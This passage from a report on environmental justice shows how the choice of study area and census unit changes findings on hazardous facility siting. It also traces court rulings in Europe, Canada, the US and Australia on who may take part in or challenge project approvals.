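| Areal apportionment | 7,500 (all of A, half of B, a tenth of C) | 4,000 | 53% |

The residents are the same under all three methods, but the area counts as a minority population under the 50 percent test with only two of them. An analyst who counts only tract A would have to rely on the "meaningfully greater" test, and if the county is also 30 percent minority, the analysis would probably end there. It would leave out thousands of people in tract B because of a boundary that the Census Bureau drew for other purposes.

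Host-tract counting is the hardest to defend here because it leaves out the half of a tract that is within a mile of the site. Counting every tract touched includes that half, but also includes 4,500 people in tract C who are probably outside the circle. In this example, the extra people from B and C nearly cancel out by luck, so the answer is close to the apportioned one.

Apportionment is more careful, but it assumes that people are spread evenly across each tract. If the half of tract B inside the circle is mostly warehouses and only 1,000 people live there, the circle holds 5,500 people, of whom 2,200 belong to minorities. The true share is then 40 percent, and the method has put the area on the wrong side of the threshold. Using block groups reduces this error, and a site visit might reveal it.

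### The same 608 facilities, counted differently

National studies also reached different results when they used different geographic units. The Claiborne residents had cited a 1987 report by the United Church of Christ, which compared zip code areas and found that those with one commercial hazardous waste facility were on average 24 percent minority, against 12 percent for those with none. In 1994 a team at the University of Massachusetts compared census tracts and found that the Black share was slightly lower in tracts with a facility than in those without one. Policy makers could conclude that the problem was serious or that it did not exist, depending on which study they read.

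Paul Mohai of the University of Michigan and Robin Saha of the University of Montana suspected that the counting was to blame. They argued in *Reassessing Racial and Socioeconomic Disparities in Environmental Justice Research* (2006) that the usual method, which compares host tracts with all other tracts, doesn't reliably separate people near a hazard from people far away. They found that 49 percent of the facilities stood within a quarter of a mile of their tract's boundary. The usual method put families just across that boundary in the comparison group, along with people on the other side of the country. Host tracts also ranged from less than a tenth of a square mile to more than 7,500 square miles, so someone counted as living near a facility could be an hour's drive from it.

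Mohai and Saha (2007), in *Racial Inequality in the Distribution of Hazardous Waste*, then repeated the count for the whole country. They used 608 commercial facilities from earlier work by the legal scholar Vicki Been, so that a different list could not explain a different result. They checked the addresses, mostly with the companies, and mapped each one. They then drew circles with radii of one, two and three miles around the facilities and used 1990 census data to calculate who lived inside. Besides areal apportionment, they used 50 percent areal containment, which counts a whole tract if at least half of its area is inside the circle and otherwise leaves it out.

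| Method, using census tracts | Nonwhite share near a facility | Nonwhite share elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Host tract only | 25.4% | 24.2% |
| Within one mile, 50 percent containment | 46.2% | 24.0% |
| Within one mile, areal apportionment | 43.2% | 24.0% |

"Nonwhite" here includes white Hispanic people. The containment rule widened the gap in the nonwhite share from about one percentage point to about 20, with the same facilities and the same census. The poverty gap also widened. Host tracts were 13.6 percent poor and other tracts 13.1 percent, but under the containment rule the poverty rate was 20.6 percent within a mile and 13 percent beyond it.

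The containment rule can be unstable for a single site. In the example above, it would count all of tracts A and B and give 66 percent. If slightly less than half of B lay inside the circle, the result would drop to 30 percent. Over hundreds of sites, such errors largely even out. Mohai and Saha repeated the calculation with block groups and zip code areas, and the racial gap under the containment rule stayed between 20 and 26 points. With apportionment, the results hardly depended on the census unit. This consistency is good evidence that the larger gap is real.

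Their choice of comparison population is more open to question. Of the 608 facilities, 519 were in metropolitan areas, where minority shares tend to be higher. The comparison group was everyone else in the United States, including people in rural areas where such a plant would never be built. The Massachusetts team had compared tracts only within metropolitan areas that already had a facility. A national comparison probably makes the gap look wider than a comparison among places that could plausibly have hosted a facility, the kind the FAA preferred at Logan. But the national comparison can't explain why the gap grew, because the host-tract figures used one too.

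Mohai and Saha also tested whether race still mattered after accounting for income, poverty, unemployment, education and occupation. For the apportionment method, they compared the 608 circles around facilities with 608 circles around random points, split between metropolitan and other areas in the same proportions. With the host-tract method, the Black and Hispanic shares of residents did not help predict where facilities were, and the strongest predictors were the kinds of jobs residents held. With either distance-based method, both shares became significant predictors. The choice of method therefore changed the apparent explanation as well as the size of the disparity, and the host-tract results could have led a reader to blame class alone.

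A circle drawn around a facility only roughly shows who is exposed to its pollution, because it doesn't account for wind, chimney height or groundwater. Mohai and Saha agreed that models of how pollution spreads could measure exposure better. They preferred distance for a national study because the data for such models were often incomplete, and because neighbours also put up with smells, lorries and falling house prices. Their argument for using a circle is much weaker for a single project with good emissions data.

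A census from one year also can't show whether companies chose minority neighbourhoods or whether minority residents moved in later because housing had become cheap. Mohai and Saha returned to this question in 2015 with 30 years of demographic data. They concluded that companies had tended to put facilities where poor and minority people already lived, according to the University of Michigan's *Targeting minority, low-income neighborhoods for hazardous waste sites*.

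## Who may take part and who may sue, 1998 to 2021

In June 1998, European governments signed a convention in the Danish city of Aarhus on whom authorities must tell about a project, who may comment on it and who may challenge it in court. President Clinton's order had not given people living near a waste facility the right to hear about the next one before an authority approved it. The convention took effect in 2001, and Labus (2026), in *The End of Plaumann in Climate Litigation*, counts 48 parties, including the EU and all its member states.

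### The Aarhus Convention and the EU directive

The EU's environmental assessment directive takes its definition of the "public concerned" from the Aarhus Convention. The term covers people whom a decision affects or is likely to affect, people who have an interest in it, and recognised environmental organisations. The convention uses "the public" more broadly, to mean any person or organisation.

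For listed activities, which include pig farms with more than 750 places for sows, the convention requires the authority to inform the public concerned early in the procedure, by public notice or individually. The authority must tell them what the project is, who will decide, when any hearing will take place and where to send comments. They can examine the documents free of charge, and the rules on comments and reasons are much the same as in the directive.

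The convention contains much less about how to find these people. Governments "should, where appropriate, encourage" developers to identify the public concerned and talk to them before applying for a permit. An authority that publishes a correct notice in a gazette nobody reads may still break the rule that notice must be effective, but someone who missed it would have to complain.

Members of the public concerned must also be able to go to court or to another independent body, if they have the sufficient interest or impaired right that the directive also requires. National law defines both terms, but must do so consistently with the aim of "wide access to justice". Everyone else has a weaker entitlement to some means of challenging breaches of environmental law, "where they meet the criteria, if any" in national law.

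In 2003 the EU added the Aarhus Convention's rules on public participation and access to justice to its environmental impact assessment directive, in almost the same words. Because the wording matches, EU judges interpret the directive in light of the convention, and they can enforce its requirement of "wide access to justice" against national laws. They have done so against national rules on the size of associations, screening decisions and earlier participation.

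### Sweden's 2,000 members

Stockholm wanted to replace overhead power lines with cables in a tunnel about a kilometre long under the hills of North Djurgården. Groundwater would leak into the tunnel, so the city needed permission to pump it out and feed water back into the ground. The regional authority expected significant effects on the groundwater. An environmental court approved the works in 2006, and a local environmental association appealed.

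Swedish law let an association appeal only if its purpose was to protect nature and the environment, and it had been active in Sweden for at least three years and had at least 2,000 members. The local group was too small, and the government acknowledged that only two associations in the country were large enough.

In *Djurgården-Lilla Värtans Miljöskyddsförening v Stockholms kommun genom dess marknämnd* (2009), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the directive did not allow this limit. A country may require that an association's purpose be to protect the environment. It may perhaps also set a minimum membership to check that the association is real and active, but the minimum must not be so high that it defeats the aim of making projects easier to challenge.

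Sweden argued that small groups had ample opportunity to take part before the decision. The judges answered that commenting on a plan and asking a court to review the result have different purposes, so being able to comment does not make up for being unable to sue. Sweden also suggested that a local group could ask one of the two large associations to appeal for it. But a large association might not care about a small project, and with many such requests, these two private organisations would have decided which local complaints reached a court, by criteria that nobody could review.

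The usual argument for such limits is that courts would otherwise have too many cases. Labus quotes Eleanor Sharpston, the advocate general in the case (an adviser who gives the judges an independent opinion before they rule), who reasoned instead that associations help the courts by acting as a filter, because they combine many people's claims in one action.

The Swedish group did not have to show that any member used the hills, whereas the US Supreme Court had required that of the Sierra Club in 1972. Europe had adopted something close to Justice Blackmun's proposal in that case to let an organisation sue because of its established purpose. The European court did not say how many members a country may require, so the courts would have to rule again on a minimum of a few hundred.

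### A neighbour and a decision not to study

Karoline Gruber owned property next to the site of a planned retail park with about 11,400 square metres of floor space in Klagenfurt, Austria. In July 2010 the provincial government decided that the project did not need an environmental impact assessment. Under Austrian law, only the developer, the participating authorities, the environmental ombudsman and the host municipality could take part in that decision or contest it. Gruber later received a copy of the decision and objected that it was based on inaccurate data about the risk to health.

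When the developer got its permit in 2012, she challenged it, arguing that an assessment should have been done. The permit authority replied that the 2010 decision not to require one had become final because nobody entitled to contest it had done so, and that it bound everyone, including her. She could still object that noise, smell or smoke from the retail park would harm her, but she could not reopen the question of whether its environmental effects should be assessed.

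In *Karoline Gruber v Unabhängiger Verwaltungssenat für Kärnten* (2015), the EU court held that the environmental impact assessment directive did not allow Austria to bar nearly everyone a project might affect from contesting the screening decision, which determines whether the project needs an assessment. Those barred included neighbours, who may well belong to the public concerned. A neighbour who meets the national test of interest or right must be able to contest the screening decision, either directly or in a later case against the permit. Gruber's right to object to noise and smell was not enough, because that procedure mainly protected private interests and had no specific environmental aim on behalf of society.

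This ruling probably matters more for affected people than the one about Sweden. A decision not to do a study leaves out all of them, at a stage when few have heard of the project, whereas a bad boundary in a study leaves out only some. The drawback is that a developer who has relied on a screening decision for two years can lose it. That seems fair if the neighbour had no earlier chance to object, but less fair if she knew and waited.

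Under the ruling, countries still define what counts as a sufficient interest or an impaired right, and they may restrict individuals to arguments about their own rights. The court left it to Austrian judges to decide whether Gruber qualified.

### Suing without having commented

A Dutch company applied in 2016 to add a building for 855 sows to a pig farm in the village of Koningsbosch. The municipality decided that no environmental impact assessment was necessary, published notices in the national and municipal gazettes, and granted the permit in 2017. Three animal protection associations and a vet, identified in court papers as LB, then sued, although none of them had commented on the draft decision.

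Dutch law let anyone comment on a draft permit. Only "interested parties", whose interests the decision directly affected, could sue, and only if they had commented first or had a reasonable excuse for not doing so. LB lived about 20 kilometres from the farm, and the Dutch court thought that she would experience none of its environmental effects and that her profession did not change this. She blamed the notice for her failure to comment. She said it had not mentioned the extension of a pig building and had invited only interested parties to respond.

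In *Stichting Varkens in Nood and Others* (2021), the judges reached different conclusions for the associations and the vet. The associations belonged to the public concerned, so the Netherlands could not require them to comment before suing, even if it made an exception for those with a reasonable excuse. The judges repeated from the Swedish case that participation and court review have different purposes. They added that an association's view of a project may change depending on the outcome of the procedure.

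If the Dutch court was right about the facts, LB did not belong to the public concerned, and the convention lets a country deny people outside that group the right to sue over the permit itself. But Dutch law had gone further than the convention by inviting everyone to comment, and a country that gives the general public that right must let people go to court to enforce it. The country may require them to have commented before they sue, unless they had a good reason not to.

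The court justified this requirement by saying that early objections can bring a dispute into the open and perhaps settle it without a trial. This reasoning is sensible and applies at least as well to the associations, since an organisation that follows pig farming is more likely than a vet two villages away to see a notice in the official gazette. The distinction follows from the text of the convention, which promises wide access to the public concerned and leaves the criteria for everyone else to national law, but it is harder to defend on practical grounds.

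The ruling protects people who find out late, which is common when notices reach only those who look for them. It refers to organisations, but its reasoning draws on an older principle that members of the public concerned may sue whatever part they played earlier.

### When the harm falls on everyone

National governments lost all three cases. The same court applies a much stricter test to people who want to sue the EU's own institutions. Under the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a person can challenge a law that is not addressed to them only if it is of "direct and individual concern" to them. There is a separate route for some measures below the level of legislation. The judges defined individual concern in 1963, in a case that the German importer Plaumann brought over the duty on clementines. The act must affect people "by reason of certain attributes which are peculiar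 to them", or because circumstances set them apart from everyone else as if the act had been addressed to them. Plaumann lost because anyone could start importing clementines.

A measure that ruins one identifiable firm can pass this test, but one that does the same damage to every household in Europe cannot, because no household differs from the rest in the required way.

The families in *Carvalho and Others v Parliament and Council* (2021) tried to get around the problem. They were 36 people from Germany, France, Italy, Portugal, Romania, Kenya and Fiji who worked in farming or tourism, and an association of young Sami from Sweden joined them. In 2018 they asked the EU's courts to annul three laws meant to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 40 percent from 1990 levels by 2030, and they wanted a cut of at least 50 to 60 percent instead.

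The applicants mainly argued that climate change harms each person differently, since some of them faced drought and others floods, heatwaves or melting snow. They also argued that rights such as property and the freedom to pursue an occupation belong to each person, so a breach concerns each holder individually, however many holders there are. In case the judges disagreed, the applicants proposed a new test under which a person could sue over a serious breach of a fundamental right when no other effective remedy existed.

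The court rejected all of this and never reached the question of whether the targets were too weak. It held that differences in how people suffer did not distinguish them in the way the test requires. It reasoned that any general law is likely to affect somebody's fundamental rights, so the families' reading would let anyone challenge such laws. The judges also held that they could not set aside conditions written into the treaty. They pointed to what they call a complete system of remedies, and held that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights does not guarantee an unconditional right to challenge legislation directly. The General Court, which had dismissed the case in 2019, had said that the families could raise the matter in a national court, which can ask the Court of Justice whether an EU law is valid.

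Critics call the result the Plaumann paradox, because the more serious the damage and the more people it reaches, the less protection each of them has. Labus argues that the court treats its own 1963 definition as treaty text, although the treaty contains only the words "direct and individual concern". In 2002, Advocate General Francis Jacobs had proposed that a "substantial adverse effect" on a person's interests should be enough to sue. The court declined to change its test then too, although Jacobs knew of no country where looser rules had overloaded the courts with cases.

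The argument that claimants can go to national courts is the weakest part of the defence. National judges cannot declare an EU law invalid, and a claimant cannot force them to refer the question to the EU's Court of Justice. Member states are also free to set stricter climate targets than the EU's, so it is hard to imagine a national case that would depend on whether the EU's target was too low.

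The court has also not always applied the test strictly. It has accepted that a trademark owner was individually concerned by a general measure, and it has been more flexible with companies in disputes over dumped imports. Labus discusses a reply from another scholar, Pagano, who notes that companies have also lost on standing in many cases. Those losses show that the court is not simply biased towards business, but they don't explain why a commercial right sets a person apart when a flooded farm does not.

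The committee that monitors the Aarhus Convention concluded that the test is "too strict to meet the criteria of the Convention". Its findings do not bind the court. In 2021 the EU gave more people the right to ask an institution to review its own administrative acts, but did not change the test. Even full compliance with the convention would not have helped the Carvalho families, since it doesn't cover legislation.

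The court's worry about giving everyone a right to sue is reasonable, but it could limit that right by asking how badly a measure harms claimants instead of requiring them to differ from everyone else. The European Court of Human Rights, a separate court, took that approach in a climate case against Switzerland in 2024. Individuals had to show a high intensity of exposure and a pressing need for protection. Four elderly women failed to do so, but the court let their association sue and ruled in its favour. A severity test would also suit AI systems better. If an automated check delays benefit payments to everyone in a country, no claimant differs from the rest, but a severity test could still single out those who lose their homes as a result.

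The EU court may be moving towards a narrower change. In April 2026 Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta proposed letting associations of judges challenge the EU's approval of justice reforms in Poland, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-555/24 P* (2026). Verfassungsblog's *An Off-Ramp for the Plaumann Paradox* (2026) interprets her central idea as being that an association defending a collective interest has a distinct interest of its own. That would help associations but not individuals like the Carvalho families.

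### Canada's "directly affected" test

While European countries argued mostly about who could go to court, Canada restricted who could speak at hearings. More than 4,000 people had signed up to speak about Northern Gateway, a proposed oil pipeline from Alberta to the Pacific coast. In January 2012 the natural resources minister, Joe Oliver, complained in an open letter that radical groups were packing hearings to delay good projects. That summer Parliament passed a budget law that replaced the environmental assessment act and amended the law on pipelines.

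Under the new rules, the National Energy Board, which regulated pipelines, had to hear anyone it considered "directly affected" by its decision on an application. It could choose whether to hear people with relevant information or expertise. Its choice of whom to hear was final. The new assessment act used the same two categories for pipelines and for projects that went before a review panel.

To take part, people had to apply and explain their interest. The board looked for a commercial or property interest, personal use of the land or its resources, or traditional use by Indigenous people. It then considered how closely the project was connected to that interest and how likely, severe and lasting the harm would be. An applicant could become an intervenor, who could file evidence and question the company, or a commenter, who could send one letter. The board could also refuse an applicant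 both roles.

In one early case, the National Energy Board refused to let Donna Sinclair of North Bay, Ontario, submit a letter about Enbridge's plan to reverse an oil pipeline that ran far to the south of her city. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld the refusal in 2014. Justice David Stratas wrote that the board's hearings were not "an open-line radio show" that anyone could dial into.

The largest test was the expansion of the Trans Mountain pipeline, which would nearly triple the flow of oil from Edmonton to the coast near Vancouver. In April 2014 the board ruled on the applications to take part:

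| Outcome | Applicants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Intervenor | 400 | 19% |
| Commenter | 1,250 | 59% |
| Refused | 468 | 22% |
| Total | 2,118 | 100% |

Several hundred of the commenters had asked to be intervenors. The board had also decided not to consider the climate effects of producing or burning the oil. To take part, a person had to be directly affected by an issue the board had accepted, so this decision excluded people whose main concern was climate change before anyone looked at their forms.

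The board had reason to give some people more time than others. The law had set it a deadline, and a family whose well lies beside the route needs more time at a hearing than the thousandth person to make a general point against oil. But intervenor and commenter status already made that distinction. Refusing the remaining 468 people spared the board only 468 letters, and it had to judge 2,118 applications to do so. The refusals also let opponents say that the regulator had chosen who it would hear.

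The government that took office in 2015 had promised to restore trust in these reviews. It appointed one expert panel on environmental assessment and another on the National Energy Board. Both reported in 2017 that many Canadians had lost confidence in the process, and that limits on participation were among the complaints. The Federal Court of Appeal cancelled the Trans Mountain approval in 2018 for reasons other than these limits. In August 2019 new laws replaced both the assessment act and the board, and dropped the "directly affected" test. The assessment agency must now give the public an opportunity to participate meaningfully, and any member of the public may make representations about a pipeline application. The new energy regulator still decides what form those representations take, and may allow a person only to send a letter.

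## Approvals overturned for leaving people out, 2017 to 2025

The Federal Court of Appeal cancelled the approval of the Trans Mountain oil pipeline expansion in August 2018, partly because of how the National Energy Board had defined the project. The expansion would carry more oil to the coast and raise the number of tankers loading near Vancouver from about five a month to 34. The board included the pipeline and the terminal in the project but left out the tankers, which would sail past the Tsleil-Waututh Nation's reserve on their way to the Pacific.

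This was one of five disputes between 2017 and 2024 in which courts in the United States, Canada and Australia sent back or cancelled an approval at least partly because assessors had drawn a boundary that left people out.

### Tankers outside the project

The board did study the tankers under the law on pipelines, and predicted that they would significantly harm the southern resident killer whales, an endangered group of about 75 animals, and Indigenous peoples' cultural practices connected with the whales. But it left shipping out of its assessment under the environmental assessment act, which allowed it to tell the federal cabinet that the project was unlikely to cause significant environmental harm.

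In *Tsleil-Waututh Nation v. Canada* (2018), Justice Eleanor Dawson held that the board had not justified excluding the extra tankers from the project. The board had no power to regulate shipping, but the tankers would come only because of the pipeline, and the board had not properly considered whether that made them part of the project. If it had included them, the cabinet would have had to decide whether the harm was justified, and Canada's law on endangered species would have required measures to reduce it. The court also found that the government had failed in its duty to consult First Nations, because its officials mostly took notes and had little authority to respond.

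The court cancelled the approval and sent the matter back. The government completed its purchase of the pipeline the next day, and later told the board to reconsider the project with the tankers included. In February 2019 the board found that the tankers would significantly harm the whales and the related cultural practices, but still recommended approval in the public interest. The cabinet approved the project again that June, and the new pipeline opened in May 2024. As with the ski resort in the Methow Valley, the government could go ahead once it had acknowledged the harm.

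### Eighty yards short of the reservation

In 2017 a US judge considered an environmental assessment whose boundary had missed the Standing Rock Sioux Reservation by about 80 yards. The Dakota Access pipeline, which carries crude oil from North Dakota to Illinois, passes under Lake Oahe, a Missouri River reservoir just upstream of the reservation. The Army Corps of Engineers had to grant an easement for the crossing, and it wrote this short assessment instead of a full impact statement.

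For its environmental justice analysis, the Corps drew a half-mile radius around the crossing. It then studied the two census tracts where crews would drill on either side of the lake. The reservation lay 0.55 miles downstream, in a different county and outside both tracts.

Only 2 percent of people in the two tracts belonged to minorities. The Corps compared the tracts with three counties, including Sioux County, where the reservation is, and found that the counties' minority share was 29 points higher. The tribe's members therefore counted in the comparison population but not in the affected population. The Corps concluded that the crossing raised no environmental justice concern for minorities.

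In *Standing Rock Sioux Tribe v. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* (2017), the Corps defended the half-mile radius as typical for transport projects and natural gas pipelines. Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court was "hard pressed" to find this reasonable. The projects the Corps cited, such as raising a bridge and reopening streets to traffic, had not involved studying oil spills. For two other oil pipelines, assessors had looked 14 miles and 40 river miles downstream.

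The Environmental Protection Agency had also advised the Corps to match the study area to the project's impacts instead of "only the area of construction disturbance". The Corps' own chief counsel had written that studying an equal distance on both sides of the pipeline made sense on land but arguably less sense in water, where a current could carry a spill downstream.

The Corps' best argument was that it had covered the tribe in a separate section. It acknowledged there that the tribe lived downstream and that many of its members were poor. But it considered mainly the effects of construction, which would be small. It discussed spills in one paragraph, calling the risk extremely low and noting that some non-tribal water intakes were closer to the crossing than the tribe's.

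Boasberg found this inadequate, because many members of the tribe fish, hunt and gather for food and could suffer more from a spill than their neighbours. He didn't require the Corps to cover that point, but he did require more than "a bare-bones conclusion". Strictly speaking, the Corps lost because it had said so little about spills. If its separate section had dealt with them properly, the half-mile radius might not have mattered.

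He also faulted the Corps' treatment of the tribe's hunting and fishing rights and of expert criticism. He sent the analysis back but didn't stop the oil, which had begun to flow that month. In 2020 he cancelled the easement because the Corps should have written a full impact statement, and ordered the pipeline shut down. An appeals court reversed that order, and the Corps let the pipeline keep running while writing the statement, according to News From The States.

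The Corps signed its decision on May 21, 2026, granting the easement with extra conditions (Corps news release, DRG News, 2026). These include better leak detection and monitoring (*US Finalizes Easement for Dakota Access Crude Oil Pipeline*, Insurance Journal, 2026). The tribe got its full study almost nine years after it won, and in the meantime the pipeline carried as much as 750,000 barrels a day.

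### Two counts of Union Hill

The dispute in Union Hill, Virginia, was about who lived inside the boundary. The Atlantic Coast Pipeline was meant to carry natural gas about 600 miles from West Virginia to North Carolina. Its developers wanted to build a compressor station, which burns gas to keep the fuel moving, in Union Hill, a rural community that freed slaves founded after the Civil War.

State officials looked up the area in EJSCREEN, an Environmental Protection Agency database that estimates the population within a circle from census figures. Residents and an anthropologist, Lakshmi Fjord, went door to door and found that more than 80 percent of the people living near the site belonged to minorities, a much larger share than EJSCREEN had estimated.

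Such a gap is not surprising in the countryside, where an estimate based on large block groups can miss a cluster of houses along one road. A survey also has weaknesses, since some households don't answer and the people conducting it may oppose the project. But a state agency could have checked the survey by knocking on the same doors.

Virginia's State Air Pollution Control Board approved the station in January 2019 without deciding which figures were right. It argued that it didn't need to, because the station would meet air quality standards and so nobody would be disproportionately harmed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff had reasoned similarly about Forest Grove and Center Springs.

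In *Friends of Buckingham v. State Air Pollution Control Board* (2020), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this argument. Virginia law required the board to consider injury to people's health and whether the site was suitable. The judges held that the board could not do this without making a finding about who lived in Union Hill. They also thought that people closest to the station might suffer more than others in the county even if pollution stayed within the limits, because fine particles can harm health below them.

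The court cancelled the permit and sent it back. The developers abandoned the whole pipeline in July 2020, after its estimated cost had risen to about $8 billion. They mainly blamed delays and legal uncertainty over other permits, so the ruling on Union Hill was probably a small part of the reason.

### Two miles for people and 31 for air

In 2019, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved three terminals for exporting liquefied natural gas on the ship channel near Brownsville, at the southern tip of Texas. FERC had predicted that each could affect air quality up to 31 miles away, but its environmental justice analysis covered only communities in census block groups within two miles.

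Everyone FERC studied lived in a community that was poor or had a large minority population. FERC asked whether anything unique to those communities, such as their health or culture, would make the effects fall harder on them. It decided that nothing would, and concluded that the projects would not harm them disproportionately. This reasoning is odd, because the study area included no other communities to compare them with.

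Residents, environmental groups and the nearby city of Port Isabel sued. In *Vecinos para el Bienestar de la Comunidad Costera v. FERC* (2021), the D.C. Circuit applied the test from the 2004 runway case and looked for a rational connection between the facts FERC found and the area it chose. FERC had found effects at 31 miles and given no reason for stopping at two miles, so the court ruled the choice arbitrary.

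The ruling let FERC either explain why two miles was enough or choose another radius, which did not have to be 31 miles. FERC might have argued, for example, that pollution beyond two miles would be too slight to matter, but it would have had to show this with its own air data.

The judges also faulted FERC's treatment of climate change, but left the approvals in place. They thought FERC could probably fix its explanations and reach the same result, and that cancelling the approvals would disrupt the projects' funding. One developer had already dropped its terminal, leaving Texas LNG and Rio Grande with its pipeline.

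FERC chose to widen the study. It asked the developers for population figures and new air models within 50 kilometres, or 31 miles. The results were very different:

| | First analysis (2019) | New analysis (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Radius | 2 miles | 31 miles |
| Areas covered | 4 to 5 | More than 370 |
| Length for Rio Grande | 5 pages | 46 pages |
| Disproportionate harm? | No | Yes |

FERC now concluded that poor and minority communities would bear most of the effects, and that those near the sites might suffer significant visual impacts. It required extra air quality measures near the sites but approved both projects again.

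The larger radius alone doesn't seem to explain the new conclusion. The people whose views would be damaged most lived near the terminals, some probably inside the old two-mile circle. FERC had also changed how it judged disproportion and now asked who would bear most of the harm.

### A new analysis that nobody could comment on

FERC had put this new analysis directly in its approval orders instead of publishing a supplemental impact statement, the update an agency must prepare when it gets significant new information. A supplemental statement would have meant releasing a draft and accepting comments for 45 days. FERC gave the public 15 days to comment on the developers' data.

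In *City of Port Isabel v. FERC* (2024), the D.C. Circuit held that a supplement was necessary. FERC had argued that it needed one only if it found a new significant effect on air quality. The court replied that, under this rule, even a large change to an environmental justice analysis could never require a supplement by itself. It held that effects on environmental justice communities can be significant in their own right.

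FERC also argued that the omission was harmless, but the record made this hard to believe. In April 2022, a model for Texas LNG had shown five cases in which pollution would exceed national limits. The comment period closed in November, and in January 2023 a final model, which FERC relied on, showed no such cases. The opponents had found discrepancies in the final model that they would have raised if given the chance.

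They also complained that FERC had used air data from a monitor in Brownsville and ignored a monitor closer to the terminals, whose readings showed possible breaches of the limit for fine particles. FERC answered that the Brownsville monitor was nearer to environmental justice communities. The court pointed out that such communities also lived near the other monitor, and that FERC had not explained why it couldn't use both.

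The opponents had also challenged the 50-kilometre radius as arbitrary, but the judges declined to rule on this because FERC had to redo the analysis anyway, which left the right distance unsettled after two rounds in court.

This time the court cancelled the approvals, which the D.C. Circuit had never done before for a gas export terminal, according to S&P Global. It did so in large part because FERC had also failed to consider a carbon capture system that the Rio Grande developer had proposed.

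The developers asked the judges to reconsider. In March 2025, in *City of Port Isabel v. FERC*, the D.C. Circuit still held that FERC had broken the law, but this time it sent the orders back without cancelling them. The judges distinguished the case from Standing Rock, where the Corps had written no impact statement and cancelling the easement removed the incentive to "build first and conduct comprehensive reviews later". FERC had written full statements after more than three years of review and comment, so the judges considered the missing steps important but not "fundamental". They also gave more weight to the companies' contracts and financing, and to thousands of local jobs.

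The point about disruption is reasonable, since these were very large projects and one terminal was expected to supply about 6 percent of current world demand. The distinction between the two errors is less convincing for the people concerned. Full impact statements existed, but their environmental justice analysis left out families living 20 miles from the terminals, and those families had no chance to comment on the second analysis.

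President Trump had revoked Executive Order 12898 in January 2025, and the judges left it to FERC to decide first what this meant. FERC's staff completed a supplemental statement, and in August 2025 the commission approved the Rio Grande project a third time. S&P Global reported that FERC no longer considered itself obliged to assess disproportionate effects on environmental justice communities, and that FERC said it had reviewed the effects on "all affected communities". FERC reaffirmed its approval of Texas LNG the same month, according to The National Law Review.

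Venable's *FERC's New LNG Order Reflects Trump Administration Priorities* (2025), a law firm's commentary, describes both orders as giving climate and environmental justice a limited role. Residents had spent six years establishing how FERC should analyse unequal harm, but FERC decided that it didn't have to analyse it. Opponents of Rio Grande went back to court in December 2025 with a petition that Earthjustice (2025) published.

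### Drilling 138 kilometres from the Tiwi Islands

In Australia, the objectors lived much further from the project. The gas company Santos planned to drill up to eight wells in the Barossa field, 138 kilometres north of the Tiwi Islands, which lie off Darwin. Dennis Tipakalippa is an elder of the Munupi clan, one of the eight clans that own the islands under Aboriginal tradition. The clan also has "sea country", an area of sea to which it has spiritual ties and where its ancestors hunted and gathered. Tipakalippa said this area extends to the drilling area and beyond.

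Under the offshore rules, a company had to consult anyone whose "functions, interests or activities" its work might affect, and show the regulator that it had. Santos emailed information to the Tiwi Land Council, a statutory body that represents the islanders, but did not consult the clans. The regulator accepted the plan in March 2022. A judge overturned that decision in September, and Santos appealed.

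The main question in the Federal Court of Australia's *Santos NA Barossa Pty Ltd v Tipakalippa* (2022) was what counts as an interest. Santos argued that the word meant legal interests, such as a fishing licence. The islanders' statutory land rights stopped at the high-water mark, and nobody had claimed native title over that part of the sea on their behalf. A company can look up licence holders on a register, but there is no list of people with a spiritual connection to the sea.

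All three judges rejected this reading. Justices Susan Kenny and Debra Mortimer pointed out that Australian public law had long protected interests that are not legal rights, and that a federal heritage law protected areas of sea for their significance to Aboriginal people without requiring anyone to own them. Santos had also accepted that Tipakalippa could sue over the decision, and the two judges thought the interests that gave him standing were closely connected with those that entitled him to be consulted. Justice Michael Lee found Santos's reasons for drawing the line at legal interests arbitrary.

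The judges could rely on Santos' own documents. Santos had written in its plan that the sea around the islands was significant to Indigenous people, that an oil spill could harm fish, and that many groups had "a direct cultural interest in decisions affecting the management of these waters". An earlier mapping exercise had included workshops with islanders. The distance of 138 kilometres was not decisive, since Santos itself had included the islands' coast in the area its work might affect.

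Santos' strongest argument was that the rule would be unworkable if a cultural connection were enough to make someone a relevant person. Companies have to consult every relevant person, and the regulation has no exception for cases where this is difficult. Santos argued that a company would therefore have to find and consult each member of every group with ties to the sea, and pointed to the "sheer magnitude" of the task. The regulator supported Santos' appeal.

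The court agreed that a company must be able to work out whom to consult, but thought this was possible. Santos' papers named several clans with responsibility for parts of the sea. Most groups have elders and family structures, and many have their own organisations, so a company can start with those.

The judges then explained how to consult a group that shares an interest. Australia's native title law requires "all the persons" in a claim group to authorise a claim, but courts have not read this as requiring every member to take part. They ask whether members had a reasonable opportunity to do so, usually through a meeting with proper notice. Kenny and Mortimer thought the same approach would work offshore, although a superficial or token effort would not be enough.

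Santos and the regulator also argued that the general public could comment earlier, when the regulator put the project proposal on its website. Lee thought it unlikely that members of the public would be "breathlessly monitoring" the site.

Under Lee's test, people still qualified only if a company could readily recognise that they had an existing interest "over and above" that of the general public, so someone in Sydney who objects to gas would not qualify. Kenny and Mortimer called this a question of fact and degree. Lee's test is close to the "directly affected" test that Canada had just abandoned, but the Australian judges allowed for cultural ties and collective interests, and a court could correct a company that applied the test too narrowly.

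The answer on workability is convincing for the Tiwi Islands, where the people were easy to find, but would be harder to apply to scattered groups with no organisation. The court didn't say how much consultation is enough, because Santos had not tried to consult the clans at all. Offshore Engineer's *Australia Court Ruling on Santos Raises Risks for Offshore Gas Projects* reported that the decision could slow other developments, including Woodside Energy's $12 billion Scarborough project. In a case note, Delic and Blight (2024) concluded that consultation should not be a "mere checkbox exercise" because a project's success depends on it.

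Santos had to stop drilling, consult the islanders and submit a new plan. The regulator accepted it in December 2023.

### Why the next Tiwi challenge failed

By then, another case from the islands was in court. In March 2020, the regulator had accepted Santos's plan to lay a 262-kilometre pipeline to carry the gas. The route came within 7 kilometres of the islands, according to a case summary by Dundas Lawyers. Three islanders sued in October 2023, and a judge temporarily stopped the work.

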